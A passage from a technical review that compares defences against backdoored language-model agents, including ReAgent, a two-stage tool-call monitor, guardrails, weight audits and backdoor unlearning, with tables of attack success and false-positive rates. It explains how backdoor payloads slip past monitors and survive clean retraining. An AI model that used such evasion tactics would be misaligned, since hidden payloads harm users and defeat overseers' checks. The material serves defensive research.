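A reliable backdoor defeats this test because its payload is also the same from sample to sample. If the assistant deletes rows on 98% of triggered requests, five independent samples would all contain a deletion about 90% of the time. Harmless queries can vary between samples because there are many ways to write them.

The table shows the range of results across the three models. ASR here is the share of malicious behaviour that got past the defence.

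| Task and backdoor | Rephrasing, ASR | Pruning, ASR | SelfCheckGPT, ASR / FPR | ReAgent, ASR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, thought-action | 46–58% | 70–74% | 52–67% / 18–31% | 24–30% / 4–5% |
| Files, action-only | 80–90% | 69–77% | 78–84% / 12–30% | 24–47% / 3–6% |
| Database, thought-action | 97–99% | 95–96% | 89–94% / 21–32% | 4–10% / 6–8% |
| Database, action-only | 97–99% | 96–97% | 88–94% / 7–14% | 2–33% / 5–10% |
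| Shopping, thought-action | 84–97% | 92–98% | 88–94% / 16–22% | 12–37% / 16–24% |
| Shopping, action-only | 89–98% | 88–99% | 82–90% / 17–26% | 10–48% / 12–22% |

ReAgent had the lowest attack success rate in every row, and its advantage was largest on the database task. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the thought-action backdoor, 4% of attacks succeeded against ReAgent, compared with 92% for SelfCheckGPT and 98% for rephrasing. Rephrasing fails here because the trigger is part of what the user wants.

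ReAgent's weakest result was against the action-only shopping backdoor on Llama3-8B, where it missed 48% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless behaviour. Buying Adidas sneakers satisfies a request for sneakers, so ReAgent has little inconsistency to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent performs poorly when the payload fits the request.

Even one of ReAgent's successful detections on this task is doubtful. The user asks for Stan Smith sneakers, and ReAgent flags the agent for choosing Adidas because the user hadn't named that brand. But Adidas makes the Stan Smith, so a clean agent would have bought the same brand. To show that an agent favours Adidas, a defender would have to compare many of its purchases with those of a clean agent.

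Harmless differences in wording also cause false alarms. If a user asks for something below $40 and the reconstructed instruction says "within my price range", the model sometimes reports a mismatch. On the file-management task, ReAgent's false positive rate was 5% to 6% for agents with no backdoor, about the same as for poisoned agents.

All three models were weak agents, completing only 10% to 32% of the file-management tasks and 17% to 40% of the database tasks. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on file management, where ReAgent let through 12% of attacks and SelfCheckGPT 23%, with false positive rates of 6% and 7%. That 11-point gap is much smaller than the 34 to 40 points between the two methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same task. The large gaps in the table may therefore not carry over to stronger agents, although one more model on one task isn't enough to establish a trend.

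### Gaps in the comparison with other defences

Li and colleagues couldn't prune GPT-3.5-Turbo because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. On the other two models, they removed the 20% of parameters closest to zero. They call this fine-pruning, but the original method removes inactive units rather than small weights, so their result is poor evidence of how well the original works.

Separately, they fine-tuned the poisoned Llama3 database agent on clean data from ShareGPT, a collection of general chatbot conversations. The attack success rate was 95% after three passes over 1,000 examples and 93% with 3,000 examples. The training that implanted the backdoor had already included 2,000 ShareGPT conversations, so the fine-tuning mostly gave the agent more of the same kind of data. Fine-tuning on correct database updates would have been a fairer test.

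Li and colleagues tested ONION, which deletes words that don't fit their sentence, only by ranking the words in each request by suspicion score. On average, about 21 words ranked above the agent triggers, while the nonsense trigger "cf" always came first. ONION would have to delete most of a typical request before it reached the trigger "update". This is good evidence that ONION can't catch triggers that are ordinary words, even without a full test of the attack success rate.

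ReAgent outperformed a few simple defences, several of them poorly suited to the task, but Li and colleagues didn't test it against trigger inversion or unlearning, so we don't know how it would compare with the strongest model-level methods. With rephrasing as the defence, attacks on the file-management task still succeeded 46% to 58% of the time. The main comparison doesn't include attack success rates without a defence, so it isn't clear how many of the failures were due to rephrasing and how many to an unreliable backdoor.

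### Judging each tool call

ReAgent's first check works only if the agent writes out its thoughts. Pallakonda and colleagues, in the September 2026 SilentCall experiments, tested a monitor that checks tool calls against the conversation instead. It has two stages:

1. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the tool call by itself and labels it safe, warning or critical.
2. A general-purpose language model, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. In the recommended set-up, only critical calls reach the judge.

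The classifier flags calls that could be dangerous, and the judge then checks whether there is a legitimate reason for them. For example, installing a scheduled job can look dangerous out of context but is harmless if the user has just asked for one.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from their training conversations. Of these, 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were copies of the credential upload. The table shows the results with different judges.

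| Calls that go to the judge | Judge | Payloads caught | FPR | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Critical | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Warning and critical | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Critical | gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Critical | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The judge removed about nine in ten of the classifier's false alarms. It received 42.9% of all calls in this test, partly because nearly a third of the calls were malicious. If ordinary traffic resembles the legitimate calls in the test, the judge would receive about 16% of it, and the average delay would be around 0.2 seconds.

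The monitor's 1.73% false alarm rate applies to each call, so if errors are independent, a harmless task of ten calls has about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm. ReAgent's rates seem to count whole tasks, so the monitor's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer interruptions.

The perfect detection rate was measured on copies of a single command, all of which the classifier scored at 0.9969 out of 1, to four decimal places. At least one harmless command scored higher, at 0.9975. Raising the threshold for a critical label to 0.99 would have cut the classifier's false positive rate to 5.0% without missing a payload, but a threshold of 0.999 would have missed every payload. Pallakonda and colleagues chose not to tune the threshold because that would have fitted the monitor to a single example.

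The classifier's training data included commands of this type, though not this exact command. Under the labelling rules, credential theft was critical, while destructive file operations and other irreversible local actions with plausible legitimate uses were only warnings. The database assistant's deletion would probably be a warning too, and in the recommended set-up, warning calls run without reaching the judge. A defender worried about deletions would have to send warning calls to the judge as well, which raised the false positive rate to 4.45% in this test.

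The judge can also make mistakes when the payload resembles the user's request. The smallest judge missed two uploads that the classifier had flagged. Both times, the user happened to be asking about credentials for the same storage service that the payload used, and in one case the judge called the upload a "reasonable, proportionate intermediate step". The two larger judges blocked both uploads. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that, unlike the date trigger in these experiments, usually appears in requests similar to the payload.

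A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. In one case, Qwen3.5-2B rightly blocked an upload but cited a destination that wasn't in the call. ReAgent relies on explanations to help users recognise false alarms, so errors like this could mislead them. In an earlier test, Pallakonda and colleagues let the judge choose words more randomly, and detection fell to 73% while the false positive rate rose to 29%.

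### Looking for patterns across a whole task

Some defences check the sequence of tool calls, since a harmful sequence can consist of individually harmless calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for calls that occur in an order the workflow doesn't allow or that don't make sense together. If the database assistant normally finds a row, changes it and replies, a deletion after the change would break the pattern. TraceAegis targets manipulated instructions and tools, so its results don't show how well it detects backdoors in a model's weights.

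A defender can also train a classifier on statistics about each task. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) used 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the number of files read and the variety of tools used. The data were 1,198 task records, half of them malicious, from six language models. Classifiers trained and tested on records from the same language model were 92.7% accurate. On records from other language models, accuracy fell to 49.2%, no better than guessing.

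Sanna attributes the drop mainly to timing, which varies a lot between models. Training on records from all six models, and telling the classifier which model produced each one, raised accuracy to 90.6%. A company that replaces the model behind its agent would therefore need to collect new records and retrain its detector.

Sanna simulated backdoors by putting malicious examples in the agent's prompt or tampering with its tools, rather than by poisoning its weights. The classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the same attacks. The attacks were also conspicuous. In one, the agents read about 12 files per task, compared with about two in normal use. A backdoor that adds one call to an otherwise normal task would change these statistics much less.

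### Testing the same agents before deployment

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect their poisoned models without waiting for a malicious call in real use. All their detection results, including those for the monitor, come from one payload, one trigger and two sizes of Qwen3 model.

High-temperature probing tests whether a model produces the payload on prompts without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the six poisoned models produced the payload, an upload, on 2.06% to 4.12% of untriggered prompts. Models trained only on the clean conversations never produced it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. The proposed rule, rejecting a model if the payload appears on more than 0.5% of 3,000 prompts, caught all six poisoned models. Extra training that penalised producing the payload without the trigger lowered the rates slightly, but they stayed well above 0.5%.

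This clear separation depends on knowing the payload. Pallakonda and colleagues searched the outputs for a string that occurs only in their upload command. They suggest that their monitor's classifier could recognise an unknown payload, but they didn't test this. The classifier wrongly flags 16% of legitimate calls on its own and 1.73% with the judge. Either rate would put a clean model far above the 0.5% limit. A defender would have to read the flagged calls and look for one that recurs, which would be harder if the payload varied.

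The weight audit measures how far the suspect and a benign model trained with the same recipe have each moved from their shared base. For each weight matrix, it calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_tuned(x) − F_base(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of weights that are no larger than x. If D is 0.0067, then at some value of x the two shares differ by 0.67 percentage points. Each model's score is its highest D across all the matrices.

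| Model size | Benign model | Poisoned model | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column matters because the poisoned models were trained on twice as much data for about twice as many steps. The difference shrinks but doesn't disappear when the number of steps is equal. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the larger model falls below that limit when the steps are equal. A second test, based on the models' internal activity, distinguished the larger poisoned models but barely distinguished the smaller ones.

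There was only one benign model of each size, so we don't know how much the score varies between benign training runs. If two such runs can differ by 25%, a ratio of 1.25 could be ordinary variation. Pallakonda and colleagues also didn't test how accurate the stated recipe must be for the audit to work.

Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy didn't reveal the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% and the benign one 55.3%. Both scored well below the base model's 67.0%, so ordinary fine-tuning caused the drop. On XSTest, the poisoned models scored higher than the benign ones. The only large difference that might have raised suspicion was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the larger poisoned model scored 84.6% and its benign counterpart 92.3%, but the smaller models differed by less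 than two points.

None of these benchmarks contains the trigger, so Pallakonda and colleagues propose tests that vary the model's context, tools and temperature and focus on any setting where its behaviour starts to change. Changing the system date to 2026 would have exposed their backdoor almost immediately, but a tester would have had to think of doing so.

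## How model-level defences perform on backdoored agents

Researchers developed most model-level defences on classifiers and chatbots and have rarely tested them on agents. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such defences on agents. The defences mostly failed in two of the studies and removed most of the backdoors in the third.

Boisvert and colleagues ran the broadest tests, using τ-Bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The payload in the main tests was a tool call that sent the user's details or goal to the attacker's server. The attacker supplied training data, published a poisoned base model, or controlled a website or tool that the teacher model used.

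### Screening the training records

A guardrail model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen the poisoned training records. The table shows the share of poisoned records each model caught, followed by its false positive rate.

| Guardrail | Web, direct poisoning | τ-Bench, direct poisoning | Web, environment poisoning | τ-Bench, environment poisoning |
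|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of the guardrails flagged poisoned records about as rarely as clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench records because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. It often flagged those details in poisoned records too, but Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the turn containing the attack.

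AprielGuard's 69.3% is the one good result, and it came from a dataset whose poisoned web pages carried a conspicuous notice ordering AI agents to register their goal at an outside address. In the direct-poisoning set, where the trigger was a bland passage about website accessibility, AprielGuard caught only 3.2% of the records. AprielGuard probably detected the injected orders, so a harmless-looking trigger would still get past it.

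Even a 69.3% detection rate leaves about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web records in the training set (the paper gives 372). Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for the attack to work, because direct poisoning of a web agent began to succeed at 225 records. But 225 was the smallest number with any success, and the next result they report is 99.1% success with 454 records. They didn't retrain an agent on the filtered data, so it isn't clear how well the attack would have worked with 380.

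The case is stronger on τ-Bench, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would miss 158 of 200 poisoned records. With direct poisoning, 100 were enough for a 97% attack success rate. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would also discard half of the clean data.

Guardrails that monitored the agents as they worked did little better. Boisvert and colleagues used Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall to check what the agent read and did, and to stop the task if anything looked malicious. Every attack on the poisoned τ-Bench customer-service agents still succeeded in the main tests. On WebArena after environment poisoning, the attack success rate was 91.7% without a guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian. LlamaFirewall had its largest effect on a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned the backdoor from retail tasks and was tested on airline tasks, reducing the rate from 54.6% to 36.8%.

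The two systems used filters for jailbreaks, insecure code, hidden characters and harmful content. A call that sends data to a web address may not match any of these filters, and Boisvert and colleagues conclude that defences have to consider the whole interaction.

A detector trained on tool calls can do better on a single call. For example, Pallakonda and colleagues built a small classifier that flagged every credential upload. But they also cite an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which two more guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop a backdoored agent from leaking user data.

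### Further training on clean data

To simulate a poisoned base model, Boisvert and colleagues started with agents whose training data contained the attack in half of the τ-Bench examples and a quarter of the WebArena examples. They then continued training on clean examples, as a developer adapting a downloaded model would.

On τ-Bench, the backdoor survived training on up to 5,000 clean examples, with the attack success rate staying above 90%. The rate was 100% after training that updated only a LoRA adapter, on 500 or 1,000 examples. It was also 100% on WebArena, although the agent's success on ordinary tasks improved at first.

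The clean τ-Bench data matched the agent's work poorly. Only 70 examples in each set were the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general tool-calling examples. The WebArena data matched much better because it was the original training set with the poisoned records removed. Neither benchmark's data contained the trigger. Li and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned their database assistant on general chat data.

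Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward for completing each task. Three passes raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training. Even if it had, a reward based only on the outcome wouldn't have penalised the agent for leaking the user's data, because it can do so and still complete the task.

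### A monitor that flagged almost everything

The third defence, Watch the Weights, records the normal range of a model's internal activity along the main directions that fine-tuning changed, then flags anything outside that range. It caught every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena samples.

The method's perfect detection rate is no evidence that it recognised the backdoor, because a detector that flagged every input would have scored almost the same. Zhong and Raghunathan, who developed the method, had reported false positive rates below 1.2%.

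The difference came from calibration. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues set the monitor's normal range using 1,000 samples from their clean fine-tuning data, at least 93% of which consisted of general tool-calling examples. They then tested it on airline tasks, where the agent talks to a customer and follows the airline's rules. These tasks produced internal activity that the calibration data hadn't covered.

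The number of calibration samples may also have affected the results on τ-Bench. With 1,280 directions and 1,000 samples, the 2t/n limit on the false positive rate exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

The WebArena calibration used 10,000 records from another web-agent dataset, which would put the limit at about 26%. The measured rate was 100%, so a shortage of samples can't be the main reason. A different project had collected the calibration records, and although they came from the same websites as the test, that evidently wasn't enough to make the agent's internal activity similar on both.

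A defender could instead calibrate on the deployed agent's own traffic, which Boisvert and colleagues didn't test. Doing so would probably reduce the false alarms, but only traffic without the trigger would be safe to use.

### Token probabilities over a whole task

CleanGen detects a chatbot's payload by comparing the probability the suspect model gives each token with the probability a reference model gives it. *BackdoorAgent* tries the same signal on agents that answer questions, write code or make driving decisions. It compares the average probability of tokens belonging to the attacker's goal with that of other tokens, and tests whether differences from a reference model can separate triggered runs from clean ones.

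The attacker's tokens had slightly higher probabilities on average, but the gap varied between tasks, and the detector did only modestly better than chance. The attacks were often effective. On GPT models, those that worked through the agent's memory succeeded 78% of the time on average.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent's harmful behaviour may come many steps after the trigger, surrounded by ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens during a task and the malicious call takes up 20 of them. If the suspect model gives those 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, the reference gives them 0.3, and the two agree on everything else, the average difference over the whole task is only 0.006. (The figures are invented.)

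A long stretch of harmless text would weaken a detector that averages over the task, but it wouldn't hide the 20 suspicious tokens from CleanGen, which compares one token at a time.

The type of attack may matter more. Most of the attacks in *BackdoorAgent* put their trigger into the agent's plan, memory or tool results, and six of the seven ran on closed models such as Claude and Gemini, whose weights only their developers can change. A clean model that reads a planted instruction may follow it too. A reference model given the same text would then also assign the attacker's action a high probability, leaving CleanGen little difference to detect. The weak signal is therefore little evidence about backdoors trained into the weights.

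The researchers call their analysis preliminary. They tested the signal that CleanGen relies on but didn't run CleanGen itself, and they published no attack success or false positive rates for it. They also pooled the detection results across tasks and attacks, which could hide a case where the signal was strong.

### Planting and unlearning a backdoor in an agent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach behind Locphylax on tool-using agents. The defender plants only one known backdoor, then unlearns it, and unlike Locphylax doesn't pull backdoors together inside the model.

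All experiments used Qwen3-8B on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tool-using tasks from daily life, banking and office work. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The seven payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The planted backdoor always differed from the attacker's in both trigger and payload.

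Huang and colleagues also trained the model to write a recognition phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the payload. This let them measure separately whether the model still recognised the trigger and whether it still acted on it.

They ran 115 experiments and classified the attacker's backdoor after the planting step as follows.

| Outcome | What happens when the attacker's trigger appears | Experiments |
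|---|---|---|
| Erased | Payload in under 5% of tasks, and the recognition phrase mostly gone | 56 |
| Rerouted | Payload in at most 5% of tasks, but the recognition phrase in at least half | 19 |
| Partial | Weakened, but not enough to count as erased or rerouted | 10 |
| Persistent | Payload in at least half of tasks | 15 |
| Planting failed | The defender's own backdoor didn't take hold | 15 |

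Planting alone therefore erased 56% of the attacker's backdoors in the 100 experiments where the planted trigger worked. Leaving out the other 15 is reasonable, since a defender can see that the planted trigger doesn't work and try again. The result would look better if measured only by attack success rate, because the original payload had also nearly disappeared in the 19 rerouted cases.

Rerouting can still be dangerous. If a backdoored agent deletes files when the user is in Reykjavik, and the defender teaches it to create a calendar event when a request is in French, the agent may start creating the calendar event for users in Reykjavik. In eight of the 19 cases, the defender's planted action ran in at least half of the tasks containing the attacker's trigger. This also happened in some of the cases counted as erased, where the recognition phrase was gone. The planted actions came from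 the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, so a real defender should choose a harmless one.

No backdoor persisted when both triggers were the same type, such as two locations or two languages. Triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues think the planting step changed which action followed that phrase. But real attackers have no reason to include such a phrase, so the pattern may not hold outside these experiments.

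### After the unlearning step

Huang and colleagues trained the model to unlearn the planted backdoor in two ways. In the first, the model learned to complete the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. This brought the backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. In the second, the model learned to announce the trigger, decline the payload and then do the task. This worked in 14 of 18 runs. There are too few runs to be sure that the first way is better.

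These 40 runs are skewed towards cases where the backdoor had partly weakened after the attacker planted it. The results are therefore good evidence about these backdoors but weaker evidence about the most persistent ones.

An attacker can make the repair harder by installing several backdoors. When a model already had two to four, planting another as a repair erased only 28 of 78 existing backdoors (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partial. Unlearning the planted backdoor then brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

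In a separate test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly. This removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least, and in one model a French trigger for sending money still worked every time.

How the attacker made the poisoned examples also affected how long a backdoor lasted. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still had success rates of 54% to 77% after planting, and rebuilt them using examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five. Five cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that an attacker could search for examples that make a backdoor more durable.

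To look for traces inside a repaired model, Huang and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state is steering the model towards. For the hidden state h_ℓ at layer ℓ, the token scores are

scores = U J_ℓ h_ℓ.

The matrix J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the final layer's state, averaged over many prompts. U converts that state into a score for each token.

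In the one model shown in detail, an address in the attacker's range made the model transfer money before the repair, and words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the repair, the same address produced a normal reply, and words from that reply dominated the last layers. Some trigger-related words were still among the ten highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers.

Huang and colleagues interpret these words as a sign that the model is still aware of the backdoor. But before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent when the address was harmless, and the model shifted towards a normal answer only at the final layer. The leftover words could therefore be a general effect of the poisoned training, and don't establish that the repaired model still recognises the attacker's trigger. A relearning test like Fu and Gao's would give better evidence of how much of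 the backdoor remains.

### Why the results point in different directions

| | Boisvert and colleagues | *BackdoorAgent* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the attack | Model weights | Mostly plans, memory or tool results | Model weights |
| Models | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, mainly 3 to 8 billion parameters | Many open and closed models | Qwen3-8B |
| Tasks in the defence tests | Customer service, websites | Questions, code, driving | Daily life, banking, office work |
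| Defences | Guardrails, clean training, Watch the Weights | Token-probability signal | Planting and unlearning |
| Result | Attacks mostly survived, or the monitor flagged nearly everything | Weak signal | Most backdoors removed |

No two of the studies tested the same defence, so their results don't contradict each other. One form of unlearning succeeded. The defences that failed were particular guardrails, one monitor calibrated on unsuitable data, one probability signal, and training that never included the trigger.

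Clean training and planting are the most similar defences, since both continue training a poisoned model without knowledge of the attacker's trigger. The backdoor survived clean training in Boisvert and colleagues' tests but often disappeared after planting in Huang and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that the planted backdoor overwrites the mechanism that the attacker's backdoor uses. The attacker's backdoor may have been unusually easy to overwrite because Huang and colleagues built both backdoors with the same procedure and a similar recognition phrase. A real defender wouldn't know how the attacker's backdoor was built.

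Clean fine-tuning may also have failed to remove the backdoors because the training was too weak. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for full clean fine-tuning, and their longest run made only about 310 weight updates. Huang and colleagues normally used a rate 30 times higher. When they tried 10⁻⁶, it was too low to install any of the seven backdoors they tested, so it may also be too low to remove one. But weak training can't explain why the backdoor still worked every time in Boisvert and colleagues' WebArena agents, which were trained at a rate of at least 10⁻⁵.

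Huang and colleagues report no control in which the poisoned model received equally strong training on clean tasks alone. Without one, it is unclear how many of the 56 erased backdoors disappeared because of the planted backdoor rather than because of strong training in general.

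## Why model-level defences are used as baselines, and how to compare fairly

A baseline is an existing method that researchers run under the same conditions as a new one to show what the new one adds. Suppose a new monitor stops 90% of the database assistant's malicious deletions. That is a large gain if the older defences stop almost none of them, but a small one if an hour of retraining would have removed the backdoor. Researchers have to run the older defences on the same poisoned agent to find out which is true.

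### What published papers compare

At least eight papers have tried model-level defences on backdoored agents. One of them, *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), trained agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots. The triggers were ordinary app icons in notifications, so an attacker could activate the backdoor by sending the phone's owner a message. *BadAgent* (2024) used poisoned records of earlier tasks to teach agents harmful tool use. According to Huang and colleagues, its backdoors could survive further training on trustworthy data.

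| Paper | Model-level defences tested | Trigger inversion | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadAgent | Clean fine-tuning | No | No |
| Li and colleagues (ReAgent) | Pruning, rephrasing, SelfCheckGPT, and smaller tests of clean fine-tuning and ONION | No | No |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Guardrails, clean training, Watch the Weights | No | No |
| *BackdoorAgent* | The token-probability signal behind CleanGen | No | No |
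| Luo and colleagues | Clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation | No | No |
| Zhang and Pei | Guardrail products, reranking of retrieved documents | No | No |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | High-temperature probing, weight audit, standard benchmarks | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Planting and unlearning a backdoor | No | Yes |

None of the eight papers tested trigger inversion, and only one tested unlearning. These two approaches are therefore not the usual baselines for agents, although they are prominent in research on language models in general. (The entries for BadAgent and for Zhang and Pei rest on short summaries in later papers, so they may be incomplete.)

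Huang and colleagues ran the only test of unlearning and call their procedure "an effective baseline", but they didn't compare it with an agent-level defence such as a monitor. Only the ReAgent paper compared a new agent-level defence with existing model-level ones. Five of the other papers are mainly about attacks and test defences to see whether the attack withstands them.

### Why trigger inversion and unlearning are missing

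Li and colleagues mention both approaches in their introduction to ReAgent. They argue that existing defences suit older language classifiers, judge single predictions instead of whole tasks, and look for anomalies that are hard to recognise because an agent's behaviour varies so much. They describe the baselines they ran as the most applicable available.

The first argument was already dated when Li and colleagues published it in June 2025. They cite examples of trigger inversion and unlearning from 2021 and 2022. By 2025, researchers had published BEEAR and CROW, which repair models that generate free text and don't need a list of labels. Either might have failed on the database assistant, but Li and colleagues had no test result to support leaving them out.

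Luo and colleagues say that their attack circumvents eight representative defences, but they tested it against only three. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of triggered inputs. It still worked on 88.9% after fine-pruning, 89.2% after Neural Attention Distillation and 86.4% after clean fine-tuning. They ruled out the other five defences by argument. One would have required training thousands of comparison models, which takes over 1,000 times as much computation as a single fine-tuning pass. The other four, including Neural Cleanse, search for a trigger or other sign of a backdoor for each possible output, which Luo and colleagues consider infeasible for an agent that produces open-ended sequences of actions.

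That objection is strong for the database assistant, which can write endless different queries, but weaker for Luo and colleagues' own agents, which choose from about ten types of action. A defender could list these types and search for a trigger for each one. Clicking and typing also need a position or a text, which makes the list much longer. But the backdoored model in the defence test had three payloads, and two of them, returning to the home screen and declaring the task complete, needed neither. Luo and colleagues could therefore have tried trigger inversion, though it might have failed to find a small icon.

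The field's conventions also do little to encourage strong baselines. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) explains that researchers judge attacks and defences by whether they succeed against each other. It names ONION, RAP and a version of STRIP as the most representative input-filtering defences, and all three ideas date from 2021 or earlier. New attacks and new defences both look better when older defences fail, so the teams presenting them have little reason to spend weeks making an older method work.

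### What a model-level baseline can show

Model-level defences are worth including mainly because the poisoned component may be the same in an agent as in a chatbot. An agent runs on an ordinary language model, so if the backdoor is in the weights, a defender can retrain or prune the model much as they would a chatbot. The agent's payload is an action in the middle of a task, which could make a repair less effective. But Huang and colleagues used a method first tested on text to remove most of their backdoors from tool-calling agents. The differences between agents and chatbots are therefore a reason to test repairs on agents rather than assume they will fail.

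A good repair might also make monitoring for backdoors unnecessary. A company may still want a monitor, because an agent with clean weights can follow malicious instructions planted in a web page. The comparison would show how much of the monitor's benefit comes from stopping backdoors.

Researchers can use existing benchmarks rather than build everything themselves. BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark for language models that generate text, covers four ways of planting a backdoor: poisoning the training data, editing the weights, tampering with hidden states and corrupting the model's written reasoning. It also provides a standard training pipeline, so different teams can build comparable poisoned models. Another benchmark, ELBA-Bench, separates attacks that fine-tune the model from those that don't.

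Neither benchmark replaces tests on agents. BackdoorLLM's scenarios cover generated text, so a team would have to add tools, tasks and a way to check whether the agent took a harmful action. The defences' published scores may also not carry over to agents. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), where AI agents wrote the poisoned training data, none of the five defences tested fully stopped the attacks. CleanGen and CROW did poorly when the payload was open-ended, such as a biased recommendation or a false statement. The database assistant's deletion is open-ended in a similar way.

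The clearest test of what an agent's context adds is to run the same detector with and without that context. Pallakonda and colleagues came close to this when they tested their monitor's classifier with and without the judge that reads the conversation. The ReAgent paper has no equivalent test. A useful baseline would be to give the same language model only the agent's actions. If this baseline caught as many attacks with as few false alarms, comparing the actions with the request and the agent's thoughts would add nothing.

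### When a baseline doesn't apply

A company that rents a model can't prune or retrain its weights. Li and colleagues correctly left the pruning results for GPT-3.5-Turbo blank in their main table. Counting a defence that nobody could run as a failure would make the new method look better than it is. The company that hosts the model does have the weights, so it can make repairs that its customers can't. A fair study can use an open model to compare all the defences, then separately compare those that need only text and tool calls.

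Poisoned memory is a stronger objection, because the weights may be clean, leaving a repair nothing to remove. In *BackdoorAgent*, one memory attack made a coding agent based on GPT-4o-mini carry out the attacker's goal in 98% of triggered tasks. The right baselines for this attack are methods that inspect stored entries or filter retrieved text. The monitor would easily outperform a weight repair, so that comparison would not be a useful test.

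Some studies use one method to represent a whole group. Das and colleagues, for example, chose CROW to represent defences that don't need a second model. They reasoned that CROW analyses the suspect model's internal activity, which depends on its weights and embeddings and determines its output, so it should cover what methods based on any of these would find.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports this only in part. It tested BEEAR, CROW and two newer methods, RepGuard and DeCE, against two types of poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its answer to the payload. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants. For example, a clean-label attack on a shopping agent could add the trigger to records in which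 Adidas shoes were the right purchase.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets and three triggers.

| Defence | Dirty-label poisoning | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

CROW would be a good substitute for BEEAR here, but a very poor one for RepGuard. RepGuard would appear to barely work in a study that used only dirty-label attacks, as would CROW in a study that used only clean-label attacks.

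Zeng and colleagues looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They picked the 60 features that contributed most to a backdoor with a rare-word trigger. With dirty-label poisoning, 35 of these features became active in the poisoned model mainly when the input contained the trigger. With clean-label poisoning, only 10 did, and most of the rest were also active on ordinary inputs or had been changed by the poisoning even without the trigger. This could explain why BEEAR and CROW, which both look for a distinctive disturbance inside the model, do so badly against clean-label backdoors. Two of the three datasets were for text classification, so the pattern may differ for agents.

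### A fair protocol

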